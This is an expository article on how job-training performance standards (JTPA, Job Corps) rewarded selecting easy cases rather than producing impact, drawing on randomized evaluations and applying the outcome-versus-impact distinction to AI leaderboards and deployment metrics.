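# When performance standards reward selection rather than impact: evidence from job training and its lessons for AI evaluation

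## Outcomes, impacts and the job-training standards

A performance standard is a target for a measured outcome, with rewards or penalties attached. Governments set such standards for schools, hospitals and welfare offices. People who build or buy artificial intelligence rely on similar figures, such as a model's place in a public ranking, the share of tasks an AI agent completes, or the number of harmful answers that remain after a company adds a filter. These figures describe what happened after somebody used a program or system, but funders and buyers usually want to know how much of it would have happened anyway.

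A US job-training program provides unusually good evidence on the difference between outcomes and impacts, because a randomized study ran alongside its scoring system. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith used that study in *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2002) and found almost no correlation between the scores and the long-run gains from training.

### A program that paid for placements

The US Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982 created what became the largest federal training program for disadvantaged workers. Federal money passed through the states to about 620 local training centers, each with a monopoly over its own territory (Barnow and Smith 2004, *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*). The centers offered classroom training for an occupation, subsidized on-the-job training at private firms, help with job search, and basic education. The money covered less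 than 3 percent of the people who qualified (Courty, Heinrich and colleagues 2011, *U.S. Employment and Training Programs and Performance Standards System Design*), so states and local centers had a great deal of freedom in deciding whom to admit.

Congress meant the training for "those who can benefit from, and are most in need of, such opportunities," though these may not be the same people. The law's basic measures of success for adults were increases in employment and earnings and reductions in welfare dependency. Measuring an increase requires a comparison, but the Labor Department, which had to turn the law into numbers, used levels instead. Barnow and Smith trace this to a mistaken belief that nearly all participants were out of work when they entered the program, so that any job at the end would count as a gain. Even if that belief had been right, a job at the end would have been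 weak evidence that the program helped, since many unemployed people find work within months on their own.

In *The JTPA Incentive System*, Courty and Marschke (2011) reconstructed the rules of 16 states for 1987 to 1989. In 1987 every state had to reward its centers on seven measures, all taken when a participant officially left the program. They included the share of adults with jobs, the average wage of those adults, and the cost per adult placed. In 1988 the department added measures taken 13 weeks after exit, such as the employment rate and weekly earnings, and by the early 1990s these had replaced the measures at exit. The department also dropped the cost measure, which critics blamed for pushing centers toward short, cheap services.

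A center that beat its standards could earn extra money. The department set most standards by starting from the 25th percentile of recent performance, which about three in four centers would exceed, and adjusting for the local economy and the people enrolled. Each state wrote its own payout rules, and no two states had the same ones. Georgia paid the full award for meeting the standard and nothing extra for exceeding it. Illinois paid more for higher performance, up to 40 percent above the standard. New Jersey paid centers according to how they ranked against one another.

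The average award in 1987 was 7 percent of a center's budget, and the largest was 57 percent. Centers could spend up to 30 percent of an award on staff pay, although Heckman and colleagues write that the money could not be used for staff bonuses. In one survey, only three of 30 administrators said they spent any of it on staff pay. Courty and Marschke offer other reasons why the awards mattered. They paid for more training, they gave mayors a success to boast about, and no other measure of a center's work was as precise or as easy to obtain.

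The Workforce Investment Act (WIA) replaced JTPA in July 2000 and moved the follow-up to six months after exit. The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) of 2014 replaced WIA, and states still develop performance measures under its Title I (*Workforce Development Activities*).

### Outcome, counterfactual and impact

Economists who evaluate such programs define two quantities for each person. The outcome, written Y1, is what happened to the person after the program. The counterfactual, Y0, is what would have happened to that person over the same period without it. The program's impact on the person is Y1 − Y0. A provider's value-added is an estimate of its average impact.

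Nobody observes both Y1 and Y0 for the same person. A center can telephone a former trainee and learn Y1. To estimate Y0, it needs a comparison group of people who resemble the trainees but did not take part, and a close match is hard to find.

Heckman and colleagues list the practical reasons for using outcomes rather than impacts. Managers need feedback while they can still act on it, but an impact study typically takes years, even when it measures only short-run impacts. Impact studies also require expensive analysts, and their results are open to dispute, either over the statistical method or, when researchers assign applicants at random, over the politics of turning some away. Averaging outcomes requires only routine records and simple arithmetic. These are good reasons to use outcomes, but none of them is a reason to think that average outcomes rise and fall with impacts.

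Suppose two centers each have 100 trainees. Center A places 80 of them in jobs, but 75 would have found work anyway. Center B places 50, of whom 30 would have found work anyway. A scores higher on the placement standard, 80 percent to 50, but its program put only 5 more trainees in work, while B's put 20 more, four times the impact. If the state pays by placement rate, A gets the award and B's managers have an incentive to imitate A.

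The quickest way to do that is to admit different people. Cream skimming means choosing cases that will score well whether or not they benefit. Suppose B has one place left and two applicants. The first has a 90 percent chance of a job with or without training. Training would raise the second's chance from 20 percent to 60. Admitting the first adds more to B's expected score, even though training would help only the second, by 40 percentage points. B could choose the first without bad intentions, since *A Formal Model of a Performance Incentive System* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) cites evidence that caseworkers predict outcomes reasonably well but impacts poorly.

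JTPA strengthened the incentive to select promising applicants by rewarding centers for average outcomes. Courty and Marschke point out that a center that cared only about its score would enroll its single most promising applicant and leave the rest of its budget unspent. No center went that far, but Mississippi was concerned enough about the problem to reserve part of its award money for centers that spent at least 85 percent of their budgets. In 1988, nine of the 16 states had measures that paid centers for enrolling people from groups with poor job prospects.

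### How much a score reveals about impact

The two centers show that a score can mislead. How often it will do so depends on how counterfactuals and impacts vary together, and a line of algebra makes the dependence exact. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together (positive), whether one tends to be high when the other is low (negative), or neither (zero). The variance of a quantity is its covariance with itself. Since the outcome is the counterfactual plus the impact,

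Cov(Y1, impact) = Cov(Y0 + impact, impact) = Var(impact) + Cov(Y0, impact).

The variance term is never negative, so differences in impact always count in the score's favor. The other term can be positive or negative, and it can be much larger than the variance term.

If everyone gains equally from training, the variance of the impact is zero, and so is its covariance with Y0, because a constant does not vary with anything. The whole expression is therefore zero. Scores will still differ between people and between centers, possibly by a lot, but only because Y0 differs. Heckman and colleagues note that conventional models of program evaluation assume equal gains. They also show that a center facing a performance standard would then admit the people with the best prospects, if every place costs the same. This cream skimming is unfair to the people most in need, who go without training, but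 it does not reduce efficiency, because total gains are the same whoever is admitted.

Now let impacts differ from person to person without any correlation with Y0. Say that counterfactual results have a standard deviation of 20 points and impacts one of 5. The covariance between outcome and impact is the variance of the impact, 5² = 25. The variance of the outcome is 20² + 5² = 425, which gives a standard deviation of about 20.6. The correlation is therefore

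25 / (20.6 × 5) ≈ 0.24.

The square of that correlation is about 0.06, so differences in score account for about 6 percent of the variation in impact. The figures are invented, but their proportions are plausible, since Heckman and colleagues report that most of the variation in JTPA participants' outcomes appears to be variation in Y0. In this case a standard does reduce efficiency, because a center that wants the award will pass over some people who would gain a lot from training in favor of others who would have done well without it.

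The little information the score still carries about impact can disappear if people with poor prospects gain somewhat more from training than people with good ones. With the same standard deviations, a correlation of −0.25 between Y0 and impact makes the two terms cancel, and the score then carries no linear information about impact. If the correlation is more negative, higher scores go with lower impacts. If instead the strongest applicants gain most, with a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between score and impact rises to about 0.65. Cream skimming can then look like good management, because it favors the people who tend to gain most. Which case describes a program is an empirical question, but no amount of outcome data can answer it, because those data do not include Y0.

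The formula also holds for centers, with averages in place of individual results. A center in an economically depressed town will have a low average Y0 even if it admits applicants by lottery. Its case mix, meaning the make-up of the people its score is based on, puts it at a disadvantage that nobody chose.

### Selected cases, selected reports and the wrong goal

The discussion so far has covered one fault, selected cases, in which the people behind different scores would have had different outcomes anyway. Two other faults can also make a score misleading, and they need separate treatment because fixing one fault can leave the others in place.

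A center can also choose which participants to report. Suppose that B serves the same 100 people with the same results but registers only 60 of them, including all 50 who found jobs. Its placement rate rises from 50 percent to 83 percent and it overtakes A, although no one's outcome has changed. Some JTPA centers did something close to this. Barnow and Smith describe centers that helped people look for work without enrolling them, then enrolled those who found a job, counted the placement and closed the file. Adjusting the score for the difficulty of the registered cases would not correct the inflated rate, because the records omit the people who were served but never registered.

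The remaining fault is a proxy that differs from the goal. A proxy is a quick or cheap measure used in place of the desired result, and JTPA used employment at 13 weeks in place of lasting earnings. If A's 5 added jobs each last ten years while B's 20 all end just after the 13-week check, A has added fifty years of work and B about five. The earlier verdict in B's favor used a correct estimate of impact on employment at 13 weeks, but that was the wrong outcome to measure. Random assignment would not fix this if the researchers stopped counting at 13 weeks.

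In job training, the error can easily favor services that help people quickly over those that help them later. Heckman and colleagues point out that one benefit of training is that it leads some people to further schooling, which lowers their earnings at first and raises them later. A trainee who leaves for a two-year college course may be among a center's best results and still lower its score. Help with job search gives trainees a good chance of having a job on the day of measurement, but perhaps little benefit afterwards.

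### AI metrics of the same form

Several common AI metrics are also averages of Y1 with no estimate of Y0 for comparison. A leaderboard, a public ranking of models by score, reports how many tasks each model got right. A deployment statistic, such as the share of a company's code that AI wrote, leaves out what the engineers would have written without AI. The score from a grader (a test suite, model or person that marks an AI system's output) is a proxy for usable work. A count of harmful outputs after a safety intervention is also an outcome, and the intervention's impact is the difference between that count and what the count would have been without the intervention.

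The analogy between job training and AI evaluation has limits. When a benchmark gives every model the same tasks, developers cannot choose their cases as a training center can, though they may still choose which results to publish. A buyer who only wants to know whether a model can do a certain task does not need the counterfactual, because Y1 answers that question. But the same number is misleading when someone reads it as a measure of how much the model has changed outcomes.

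## Test whether the score predicts impact

A funder can use an experiment on the same program to test whether a performance score predicts impact. The test requires each group's score and the program's average impact on that group, for many groups of participants. If the program had larger impacts on the groups with higher scores, the score is a usable guide to impact.

### The procedure

Evaluators estimate the impacts by random assignment, using a lottery to admit some applicants to the program and reject others. Because only chance decides who is admitted, the difference between the two groups' later average earnings estimates the program's average impact. Evaluators can estimate only average impacts this way, but they can do so for any group defined by facts recorded before the lottery, such as women with twelve years of schooling. They can't do so for groups defined by later events,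 such as finishing the course, because nobody knows which of the rejected applicants would have finished.

The evaluator then takes three steps:

1. Split the sample into groups and, within each group, subtract the average outcome of the people turned away from the average outcome of the people offered a place.
2. Compute each group's score from people who went through the program, using the same rules as the performance system.
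3. Regress impact on score, which means finding the straight line, impact = a + b × score, that fits the groups best.

The slope b is the change in impact associated with one more unit of score. If it is negative, a manager who admits more people from high-scoring groups lowers the program's total gains. R², which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in impact that the line accounts for. A score with a positive slope but an R² near zero is still a poor basis for rewards, because those rewards would depend mostly on luck.

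Some people who win a place never take it up. If 60 percent of winners enroll, and winners earn on average $600 more than losers, the average gain per participant is $600 / 0.6 = $1,000. This assumes that the offer alone had no effect on the earnings of winners who didn't enroll.

### The JTPA test

*Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) reports the results of this test for JTPA. The data came from the National JTPA Study, in which 16 training centers randomly assigned accepted applicants to a treatment group, which could use the program, or a control group, which could not for the next 18 months. Surveys recorded jobs and earnings for everyone about 18 months after assignment, and for a random subsample about 30 months after. In the treatment group, 41 percent of the men and 37 percent of the women never took part, so the researchers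 scaled up the impacts as described above.

They sorted the adults into 43 subgroups by race, age, education, marital status, time since last job, welfare receipt, food stamp receipt, and training center. A person with complete data belongs to eight of these subgroups, so they hold less information than 43 separate groups would. For scores, the researchers used four official JTPA measures: the hourly wage and the employment rate at program exit, and weekly earnings and the employment rate 13 weeks later. They did not have the centers' telephone records, so they rebuilt the measures from the job histories in the surveys.

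The table gives the slopes for earnings. An asterisk marks a slope statistically significant at the 10 percent level, meaning that a slope at least that far from zero would occur less than one time in ten if score and impact were unrelated.

| Difference in score between subgroups | Women, 18-month impact | Women, 30-month impact | Men, 18-month impact | Men, 30-month impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
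| $1 more in hourly wage at exit | −$578* | −$1,730 | +$465 | −$1,406 |
| $1 more in weekly earnings at 13 weeks | −$4 | −$12 | +$7 | −$21 |
| 10 points more employment at exit | −$12 | −$207 | +$254* | +$367 |
| 10 points more employment at 13 weeks | +$151 | −$187 | +$258 | +$1,872* |

The top left figure means that when one subgroup of women left the program with an average wage a dollar higher than another's, training had raised its earnings over 18 months by $577.61 less (p = 0.06). The wage at exit accounts for only 8 percent of the variation in impact (R² = 0.08). A higher wage at exit also went with smaller gains in employment over 18 months (p = 0.02), and that regression had the highest R² of all, 0.12.

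The standards predicted impact better for men. Subgroups of men with higher employment 13 weeks after exit had larger gains in earnings over 30 months and in months of employment over 18 months. Subgroups with higher employment at exit had larger earnings gains over 18 months but smaller employment gains over 30 months (p = 0.09), so a center that pursued this measure would have moved toward one of the program's goals and away from another.

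There were 32 regressions, one for each combination of four scores, four impacts and two sexes. Seven slopes are significant at the 10 percent level, four negative and three positive, and chance alone would produce about three significant slopes. Given the number of regressions, the safer conclusion is the one in Heckman and colleagues' summary, that the scores have "essentially a zero correlation" with long-run impacts, although they stress the negative slopes, which they call perverse.

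The scores often predicted impacts less well at 30 months than at 18, so the weak 18-month results probably weren't just due to people giving up work while they trained. There is also little sign that prediction improved when the Labor Department moved its measurements from exit to 13 weeks later. Heckman and colleagues write that R² nearly always fell with the later measures, though in their table it fell in only 10 of 16 comparisons.

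### A second method: matching percentiles

Subgroup averages hide the differences between people within a subgroup. To estimate these differences, Heckman and colleagues added an assumption called rank preservation. Suppose we rank the treated women by their earnings over the 18 months, and rank the control women separately in the same way. Under rank preservation, a woman at the 60th percentile of the treated group would have been at the 60th percentile of the control group if she had not had access to the program. The impact on women at any percentile is then the difference between the two groups' earnings at that percentile.

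For women, the gap was zero up to the 20th percentile, where nobody in either line had earnings. It stayed around $800 from the 20th to the 90th percentile and rose in the top tenth. For men, it was fairly flat from the 10th percentile to the 50th, then dipped and rose again, with wide margins of error.

So a woman at the 85th percentile would have looked much more successful than a woman at the 30th, although the program had raised both women's earnings by about the same amount. Because the gains were close to equal, the authors think cream skimming did little harm to efficiency. The exception is the bottom fifth, where low outcomes did go with low impacts.

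No experiment can confirm rank preservation. Suppose two people would earn 10 and 20 without training, and two similar people earn 15 and 25 with it. If ranks hold, training adds 5 to each person's earnings. But the same four numbers would appear if training raised the first person's earnings from 10 to 25 and lowered the second's from 20 to 15. The average gain would still be 5, but only the person who ends up earning more would have benefited. The subgroup regressions do not assume rank preservation, which is a reason to give them more weight.

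### The Job Corps test

Most of the JTPA subgroups were defined by participants' characteristics, but governments pay or penalize centers. A later experiment, on Job Corps, made it possible to compare centers directly. This mostly residential federal program gives disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24 a basic education and training in a trade. *National Job Corps Study* (Burghardt and Schochet, 2001) describes how the program rated its centers in the mid-1990s. The measures included gains in reading and math, the share of students who earned a high school equivalency certificate (GED), the share who completed a trade, the placement rate and the average wage at placement. The national office expressed each result as a percentage of a target, took a weighted average and ranked the centers. The ratings were a factor in awarding contracts, and many operators tied staff rewards to them.

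Between late 1994 and early 1996, researchers randomly assigned nearly 81,000 eligible applicants and kept about 6,000 of them out of Job Corps for three years as a control group. To compare centers, the researchers needed to know where the control group would have gone, so admissions counselors predicted which center each applicant would attend before random assignment. These predictions were about 95 percent accurate for the applicants who enrolled (Fortson and Schochet, 2011, *Analysis of Associations between Contemporaneous Job Corps Performance Measures and Impact Estimates*).

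Only 50 of 105 centers stayed in the same quarter of the ranking from one year to the next. Burghardt and Schochet therefore counted a center as high-performing only if it was in the top third three years running, and as low-performing only if it was in the bottom third three years running. That gave 17 high-performing centers, 18 low-performing ones and 68 in between.

*National Job Corps Study and Longer-Term Follow-Up Study* (Schochet, Burghardt and McConnell, 2006) used Social Security records to add up what each group earned from 1998 to 2004. The program group in this table includes applicants who won a place but did not enroll.

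| Rating of the center | Program group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $61,582 | $61,749 | −$167 |
| Medium | $51,776 | $51,920 | −$144 |
| Low | $46,414 | $43,496 | +$2,918 |

Applicants with places at high-rated centers went on to earn about $15,000 more than applicants with places at low-rated ones. Among applicants the lottery kept out of Job Corps, the gap between those who would have gone to high-rated and low-rated centers was even larger, at about $18,000. The high-rated centers had applicants who would have done well anyway. Without the figures for the applicants kept out, almost anyone would have credited the centers with the $15,000 gap.

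These figures don't justify reversing the ranking. None of the yearly impacts that Schochet and colleagues report from these records for high-, medium- or low-rated centers is statistically significant, and surveys over the first four years showed no consistent order among the three groups. In the third year, medium-rated centers had the largest impact on weekly earnings, at $29 per participant, compared with $14 at high-rated centers and $9 at low-rated ones. In the fourth year, high-rated centers had a slightly larger impact than the other two groups, at $29 compared with $23 and $20. Schochet and Burghardt (2008), in *Do Job Corps performance measures track program impacts?*, used nine years of follow-up data and again found no association between a center's rating and its impact.

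Burghardt and Schochet offer two explanations. One is that the centers served different applicants. At high-rated centers, 76 percent had not completed twelfth grade, compared with 83 percent at low-rated centers. The other is that the measures were weak proxies. Apart from the question of impact, placement soon after leaving was a poor guide to later outcomes. Among individual students, its correlation with weekly earnings in the fourth year was only 0.11, so it accounted for about 1 percent of the variation.

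Grouping centers into three broad classes might hide a relationship, so Fortson and Schochet compared 100 centers individually. The correlation between a center's overall rating and its impact on 1998 earnings was −0.09, which is not distinguishable from zero. For the GED rating, the correlation was −0.28, which is statistically significant. Centers with higher GED ratings tended to raise earnings less. A few ratings correlated weakly, in the right direction, with impacts on education. For example, the placement rating had a correlation of 0.23 with the impact on vocational certificates. Adjusting the ratings for students' characteristics did not make them predict impacts. *When Do Regression-Adjusted Performance Measures Track Longer-Term Program Impacts?* (Schochet, 2014) confirms this result.

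### How much noise could hide

The obvious objection is that impact estimates for single centers are very rough. Estimated effects on 1998 earnings ranged from a loss of $8,566 to a gain of $10,908, and only 40 of the 100 centers had at least 100 people in the follow-up sample. Much of that spread must be chance, which pulls any correlation with the score toward zero.

Noise in the estimated impacts shrinks the observed correlation, which equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the share of variation in those estimates that is real. With 100 centers, an observed correlation of −0.09 has a 95 percent confidence interval that reaches up to about 0.11. If a quarter of the variation is real, the square root is 0.5, and the true correlation could be as high as 0.22. If only a tenth is real, it could be as high as about 0.34. The calculation is rough and these shares are guesses, but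 the results suggest that noise could hide a modest relationship and is unlikely to hide a strong one.

It is also possible that the centers hardly differed in their true impacts, leaving no differences for a score to predict. Job Corps raised earnings in the first two years after students left, but Schochet and colleagues found no effect on earnings for the full sample from the fifth year to the tenth. The centers would have hardly differed if every center's long-run impact was near zero. Even so, a government that used the ratings to award contracts was rewarding something other than impact.

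One set of scores, which Fortson and Schochet built from the survey outcomes of the experiment's own treatment group, did correlate with impacts. Part of that correlation is automatic because the treatment group's average goes into both the score and the impact, so a center whose sampled students happened to do well gets a high figure for each. An evaluator can avoid this by splitting the treatment group at random, using one half to compute the score and the other to estimate the impact. Heckman and colleagues took their scores and impacts from the same surveys, which would tend to push their slopes upward, but 20 of the 32 slopes were negative.

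### Earlier studies, including the favorable ones

Heckman and colleagues list six other studies that compared short-run scores with estimated impacts. They say four agree with their own result: Gay and Borus (1980), Cragg (1997), Barnow (1999) and the Job Corps report by Burghardt and Schochet. Friedlander (1988) and Zornitsky and colleagues (1988) had more mixed results. The table covers all of these except the Job Corps report.

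| Study | Program | Source of the impact estimates | Did scores track impacts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay and Borus | Four federal programs, 1968–70 | Matched comparison group | Not consistently; changes in weeks worked and wages did better than employment after the program |
| Friedlander | Mandatory welfare-to-work programs in five places | Random assignment | Employment tracked earnings gains in most programs, but not welfare savings |
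| Zornitsky and colleagues | Training of welfare recipients as home health aides | Random assignment | Yes for earnings gains |
| Cragg | JTPA, 1983–87 | Participants' earnings before and after | No; people with more work experience gained less |
| Barnow | JTPA, 1987–89 | Random assignment | Weakly at best |

A count of four against two makes the evidence look more one-sided than it is. Cragg had no control group, and Barnow used the same experiment as Heckman and colleagues. The randomized evidence therefore comes from four sources: JTPA, Job Corps, the home health aide program, and the welfare-to-work experiments. Outcome scores had at least some success in the last two, so the evidence doesn't show that outcomes never track impacts.

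The clearest evidence that scores can predict impact comes from the home health aide program. Every score that Zornitsky and colleagues tried correlated with earnings gains in the expected direction, and the correlations for scores based on employment and earnings were statistically significant or close to it. Scores taken three months after the program predicted gains better than scores taken at its end, but waiting six months added little. Heckman and colleagues attribute the success to uniformity. The trainees were all long-standing welfare recipients, and they all received the same training for a single occupation in high demand. Few of them probably went on to further schooling, which lowers early scores.

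The arithmetic supports this explanation. In the earlier example, where counterfactuals varied four times as much as impacts, the correlation between outcome and impact was 0.24. Suppose instead that participants are so alike that counterfactuals and impacts both have a standard deviation of 5 points and are still uncorrelated. The variance of the outcome falls to 5² + 5² = 50, its standard deviation is about 7.1, and its correlation with impact rises to 25 / (7.1 × 5), or about 0.7. When people would have fared much the same without a program, differences in their outcomes come mostly from the program.

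### Where the JTPA test can mislead

The 16 JTPA centers volunteered. The evaluators had tried to choose sites at random, but too many centers refused. The evaluators also left out the smallest centers to save money. On average, the 16 resembled the rest of the program, and Heckman and colleagues describe their results as suggestive for JTPA as a whole.

The subgroup impacts are also noisy, especially at 30 months, when the sample had shrunk to 1,147 women from 4,886 at 18 months. The program appears to have lowered earnings by $7,677 for women who had last worked three to five months before they applied, and raised them by $5,245 for women who had last worked nine to eleven months before. The authors could find no sensible pattern in such figures. Some of the low R² values must reflect this noise, so the low values alone do not show that the scores were useless.

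A less obvious problem is that the performance standards had already shaped the program before anyone tested them. Heckman and colleagues give an example with two groups and two services:

| | Classroom training | Help with job search |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | Impact 100, score 20 | Impact 40, score 40 |
| Group B | Impact 30, score 10 | Impact 40, score 40 |

Staff who care only about impact will send group A to the classroom and help group B look for work, for an average impact of 70 if the groups are the same size. If staff care only about the score, they will help both groups look for work, and the average impact will fall to 40. An evaluator will later find that the two groups have the same score and the same impact, and won't be able to detect the loss from those data.

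Screening applicants before the experiment causes a similar difficulty. The experiment covered only people whom the centers had accepted, and the Corpus Christi center accepted only about a third of its applicants. If staff had already turned away everyone with a low expected score, the remaining people would all have similar scores, and the regression would have little variation from which to estimate how impact changes with the score. A score could then be a bad guide to whom to admit and still show no relationship with impact, positive or negative, among those admitted.

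The test also can't show whether standards make staff work harder. If extra effort had raised every participant's gain by $100, the line would have shifted up by $100 without changing slope. A score can therefore fail this test and still be part of a system that does some good.

### Running the same test on an AI metric

To test a leaderboard, an evaluator would use models in place of subgroups. The evaluator would randomly assign workers or jobs to different models or to no model, measure how much work got done, and regress each model's impact on its leaderboard score. Ranking is simpler here than in job training because random assignment gives every model the same counterfactual on average, so the evaluator can rank the models by outcomes alone. The evaluator still needs the group without AI to find out whether any of the models helped, and by how much.

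Most of the experiments needed for this do not exist yet. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes the usual design of randomized trials of generative AI, in which some workers get the technology and others do not, and researchers compare the time taken or have independent evaluators judge the quality of the work. A trial of this kind with a single model cannot show whether impact rises with the benchmark score, because it includes only one score. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) comes closer. It reports a randomized trial with more than 500 managers, data analysts and consultants that relates their productivity to the inputs used in training the models. A test of a leaderboard would use the same design with benchmark scores in place of training inputs. For coding, the title of *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026)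 states a negative result.

The number of models matters as much as the number of workers. With 100 Job Corps centers, a correlation of about 0.2 is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. With ten models, the correlation has to exceed 0.63, so a small trial could easily miss a useful relationship. The models should also cover a wide range of scores. A company that tries out only the top five on a leaderboard will learn little about whether the ranking matters, because it has excluded weak models much as a training center turns away weak applicants.

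A deployment statistic such as an agent's completion rate needs a different design because the cases vary. The evaluator would define groups of tasks or teams before the trial and withhold the agent from a random share of the tasks in each group. The evaluator would then check whether the agent adds most in the groups where its completion rate is highest. It may not do so if the highest rates are on easy tasks that employees would have finished anyway. A completion rate should be more informative for a narrow tool that handles similar requests, for the same reason that scores worked for the home health aides.

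In both designs, the evaluator should choose an outcome the user wants to last, such as software that still works months later, and measure it separately from the score. Waiting is harder in AI than in job training because a company may withdraw a model before a six-month follow-up is complete, whereas Job Corps centers were still operating when the nine-year results came in. The follow-up results would still help anyone who chooses the next model by the same benchmark.

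## Find out who chose the cases

A score can fail to track impact because someone selected the cases behind it. *What Do Bureaucrats Do?* (Heckman, Smith and Taber, 1996) reports that critics of JTPA argued its standards gave managers a reason to encourage skimming by caseworkers. That is plausible, but the participants could have differed from the people Congress meant to help even without skimming, because eligibility rules, word of mouth and applicants' own decisions had narrowed the pool before a caseworker saw anyone.

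### Compare the people at successive stages

To take part in JTPA, a person had to qualify, hear about the program, apply, be accepted and enroll. The center then provided a particular service. Some people dropped out at every stage, and an evaluator can compare those who went on with those who didn't.

| Stage | Who mainly decides | Whom to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Legislators | People who qualify and the whole population |
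| Awareness | Potential applicants, with some influence from outreach | Eligible people who have and haven't heard of the program |
| Application | Applicants | Applicants and people who knew of the program but didn't apply |
| Acceptance | Staff, though applicants can give up | Accepted and rejected applicants |
| Enrollment | Staff and applicants | Accepted applicants who did and didn't enroll |
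| Type of service | Staff and participants | Participants in different services |

Heckman and colleagues made most of these comparisons for JTPA. They used a national household survey to study who qualified. For the later stages they used data from four centers in the JTPA experiment: Corpus Christi, Fort Wayne, Jersey City and Providence. They had no separate record of who applied, so they combined application with acceptance. A person's chance of taking part is then a product of four probabilities:

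P(takes part) = P(eligible) × P(aware, if eligible) × P(applies and is accepted, if aware) × P(enrolls, if accepted).

To see how much a stage contributes to the gap between two groups, they multiplied the difference at that stage by the probabilities at the other three. The table gives some of their results in percentage points, holding other measured characteristics equal. About 3 percent of people took part, so a gap of 0.16 points is about a twentieth of the overall rate.

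| Comparison | Eligibility | Awareness | Application and acceptance | Enrollment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men, relative to white men | +0.180 | +0.066 | −0.052 | −0.036 | +0.158 |
| Black women, relative to white women | +0.177 | +0.049 | −0.010 | −0.033 | +0.182 |
| Women with under 10 years of school, relative to women with 12 | +0.125 | −0.096 | −0.012 | −0.018 | 0.000 |

In the bottom row, women with little schooling were more likely to qualify than women with twelve years, but no more likely to take part, so they were underrepresented in the program. About three-quarters of this shortfall arose at the awareness stage, before they had any contact with a caseworker. Someone who only compared participants with the eligible population could wrongly attribute it to skimming by caseworkers.

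Among eligible people outside JTPA, only 35 percent of men and 42 percent of women had heard of the program under its local name. Only 13 percent of the men and 19 percent of the women had both heard of it and believed they qualified. Centers did little marketing, which limited how much they could skim at this stage by advertising selectively. Adults who received Food Stamps were more likely than others to know about JTPA, and a center trying to raise its score would have been unlikely to seek them out.

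For Black men and women, by contrast, a reassuring total conceals a problem. They were more likely than white people to take part, but only because they were more likely to qualify and to have heard of the program. At the stages where staff helped decide who continued, they were less likely to continue. In 1991 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, charged that the pursuit of awards led centers to deny training to women and minorities or steer them into the least productive kinds. Heckman and colleagues think the concern about minorities may have been justified.

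### Separate the staff's choices from the applicants'

Applicants can drop out by choice, so a gap between groups at acceptance or enrollment doesn't prove skimming. Men who had recently lost a job or started looking for work again were more likely to apply and be accepted than men who had been unemployed for over six months. A center trying to raise its score would want them because they had good job prospects. But they also had good reason to apply, perhaps as another way of looking for a job.

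Family income is just as hard to interpret. Among accepted adults, men with family incomes above $15,000 were about 10 percentage points more likely to enroll than men with less than $3,000, and the difference was about 14 points for women. Staff may have preferred applicants with higher incomes. But JTPA rarely paid trainees a stipend, so some poorer applicants may have dropped out because they couldn't afford to train.

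Centers could skim most easily at enrollment, because only enrolled people counted toward their scores. Accepted women whose families received Food Stamps were about 5 percentage points less likely to enroll than other accepted women. Young men who had never worked were 13 percentage points less likely to enroll than those with jobs. Skimming would produce gaps like these, but most other characteristics showed no consistent pattern.

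Heckman and colleagues put more weight on differences between centers. A center could wait to enroll an applicant in on-the-job training until a firm agreed to take that person, but it had less room to wait with classroom training. They therefore expect lower enrollment where on-the-job training dominates. They describe Corpus Christi as mainly a provider of classroom training, and it enrolled more of its accepted adults than Fort Wayne or Jersey City. But their figures don't fit this account, so the differences between centers are weak evidence of skimming. Corpus Christi recommended on-the-job training for 52 percent of accepted applicants and classroom training for 34 percent. Jersey City recommended classroom training most often, for 46 percent, yet it had the lowest adult enrollment of the four centers after adjustment for applicants' characteristics.

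Records of everyone who applied would be better evidence, but in the experiment only Corpus Christi had good ones. About two-thirds of its applicants never reached random assignment, which left much room for selection. *What Do Bureaucrats Do?* used these records to follow people from application to enrollment and found that caseworkers preferred applicants with weak job prospects, the reverse of skimming. Part of this pattern could arise because applicants with good prospects are more likely to find a job and drop out before they enroll. Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with heavy skimming.

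Several things could have weakened or outweighed the incentive to skim. Caseworkers may have wanted to help the people who were worst off. Individual caseworkers had little to gain from the awards, which went to the center's budget. Centers also had to satisfy local politicians, businesses and community groups. And every state with a center in the experiment adjusted its standards for participants' characteristics, which would have reduced the reward for choosing easy cases.

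By contrast, Carolyn Heinrich found that staff at an Illinois center skimmed both when they enrolled people and when they assigned them to services. In 2002, the GAO concluded that under WIA, JTPA's successor, the need to meet performance levels might be the main factor in local decisions about who received services. The evidence suggests that staff skimmed in some places, but it doesn't justify assuming that a center with a high score must have skimmed.

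Comparing places with different rewards but similar applicants isolates the staff's role in selection more cleanly. JTPA allows such comparisons because each state wrote its own award rules. Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond (1993) studied the effect of skimming on JTPA placement rates, but Courty and Marschke object that the study relied on the federal guidelines, which can misrepresent the incentives a center faced.

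Cragg (1997) used differences between states and measured applicants' work experience by the share of time they had worked since leaving school. Experience strongly predicted employment after the program, so a center trying to raise its score would favor experienced applicants. But experienced applicants' earnings rose less, which suggests that selecting for experience would have reduced the program's total gains. However, Cragg compared earnings before and after the program, which may mislead because people who apply during an unusually bad spell often recover without help, and the comparison counts that recovery as a gain.

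### The efficiency cost was small

The efficiency loss from skimming is the average impact on the people a center would otherwise have served, minus the average impact on the people it did serve. If the difference is negative, skimming raised the program's total gains. Heckman and colleagues conclude that the gain or loss in JTPA was small.

In the experiment, favoring applicants who were likely to score well could have raised or lowered total gains, depending on the group. Men who had a job when they applied gained $2,839 in earnings over 18 months, while unemployed men gained $719 and men who were not looking for work lost $2,194. Men with jobs also tended to score well, so a center that favored them would have raised total gains. Women on welfare gained $3,624 over 30 months, while other women lost $947. Women on welfare tended to score poorly, so a center that avoided them would have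 lowered total gains.

Neither result is secure. Heckman and colleagues ran 32 tests of whether impacts differed between groups defined by work status, schooling, welfare receipt or time since the last job. Five were significant at the 5 percent level, compared with the one or two expected by chance alone. The estimates also often changed a good deal between 18 and 30 months.

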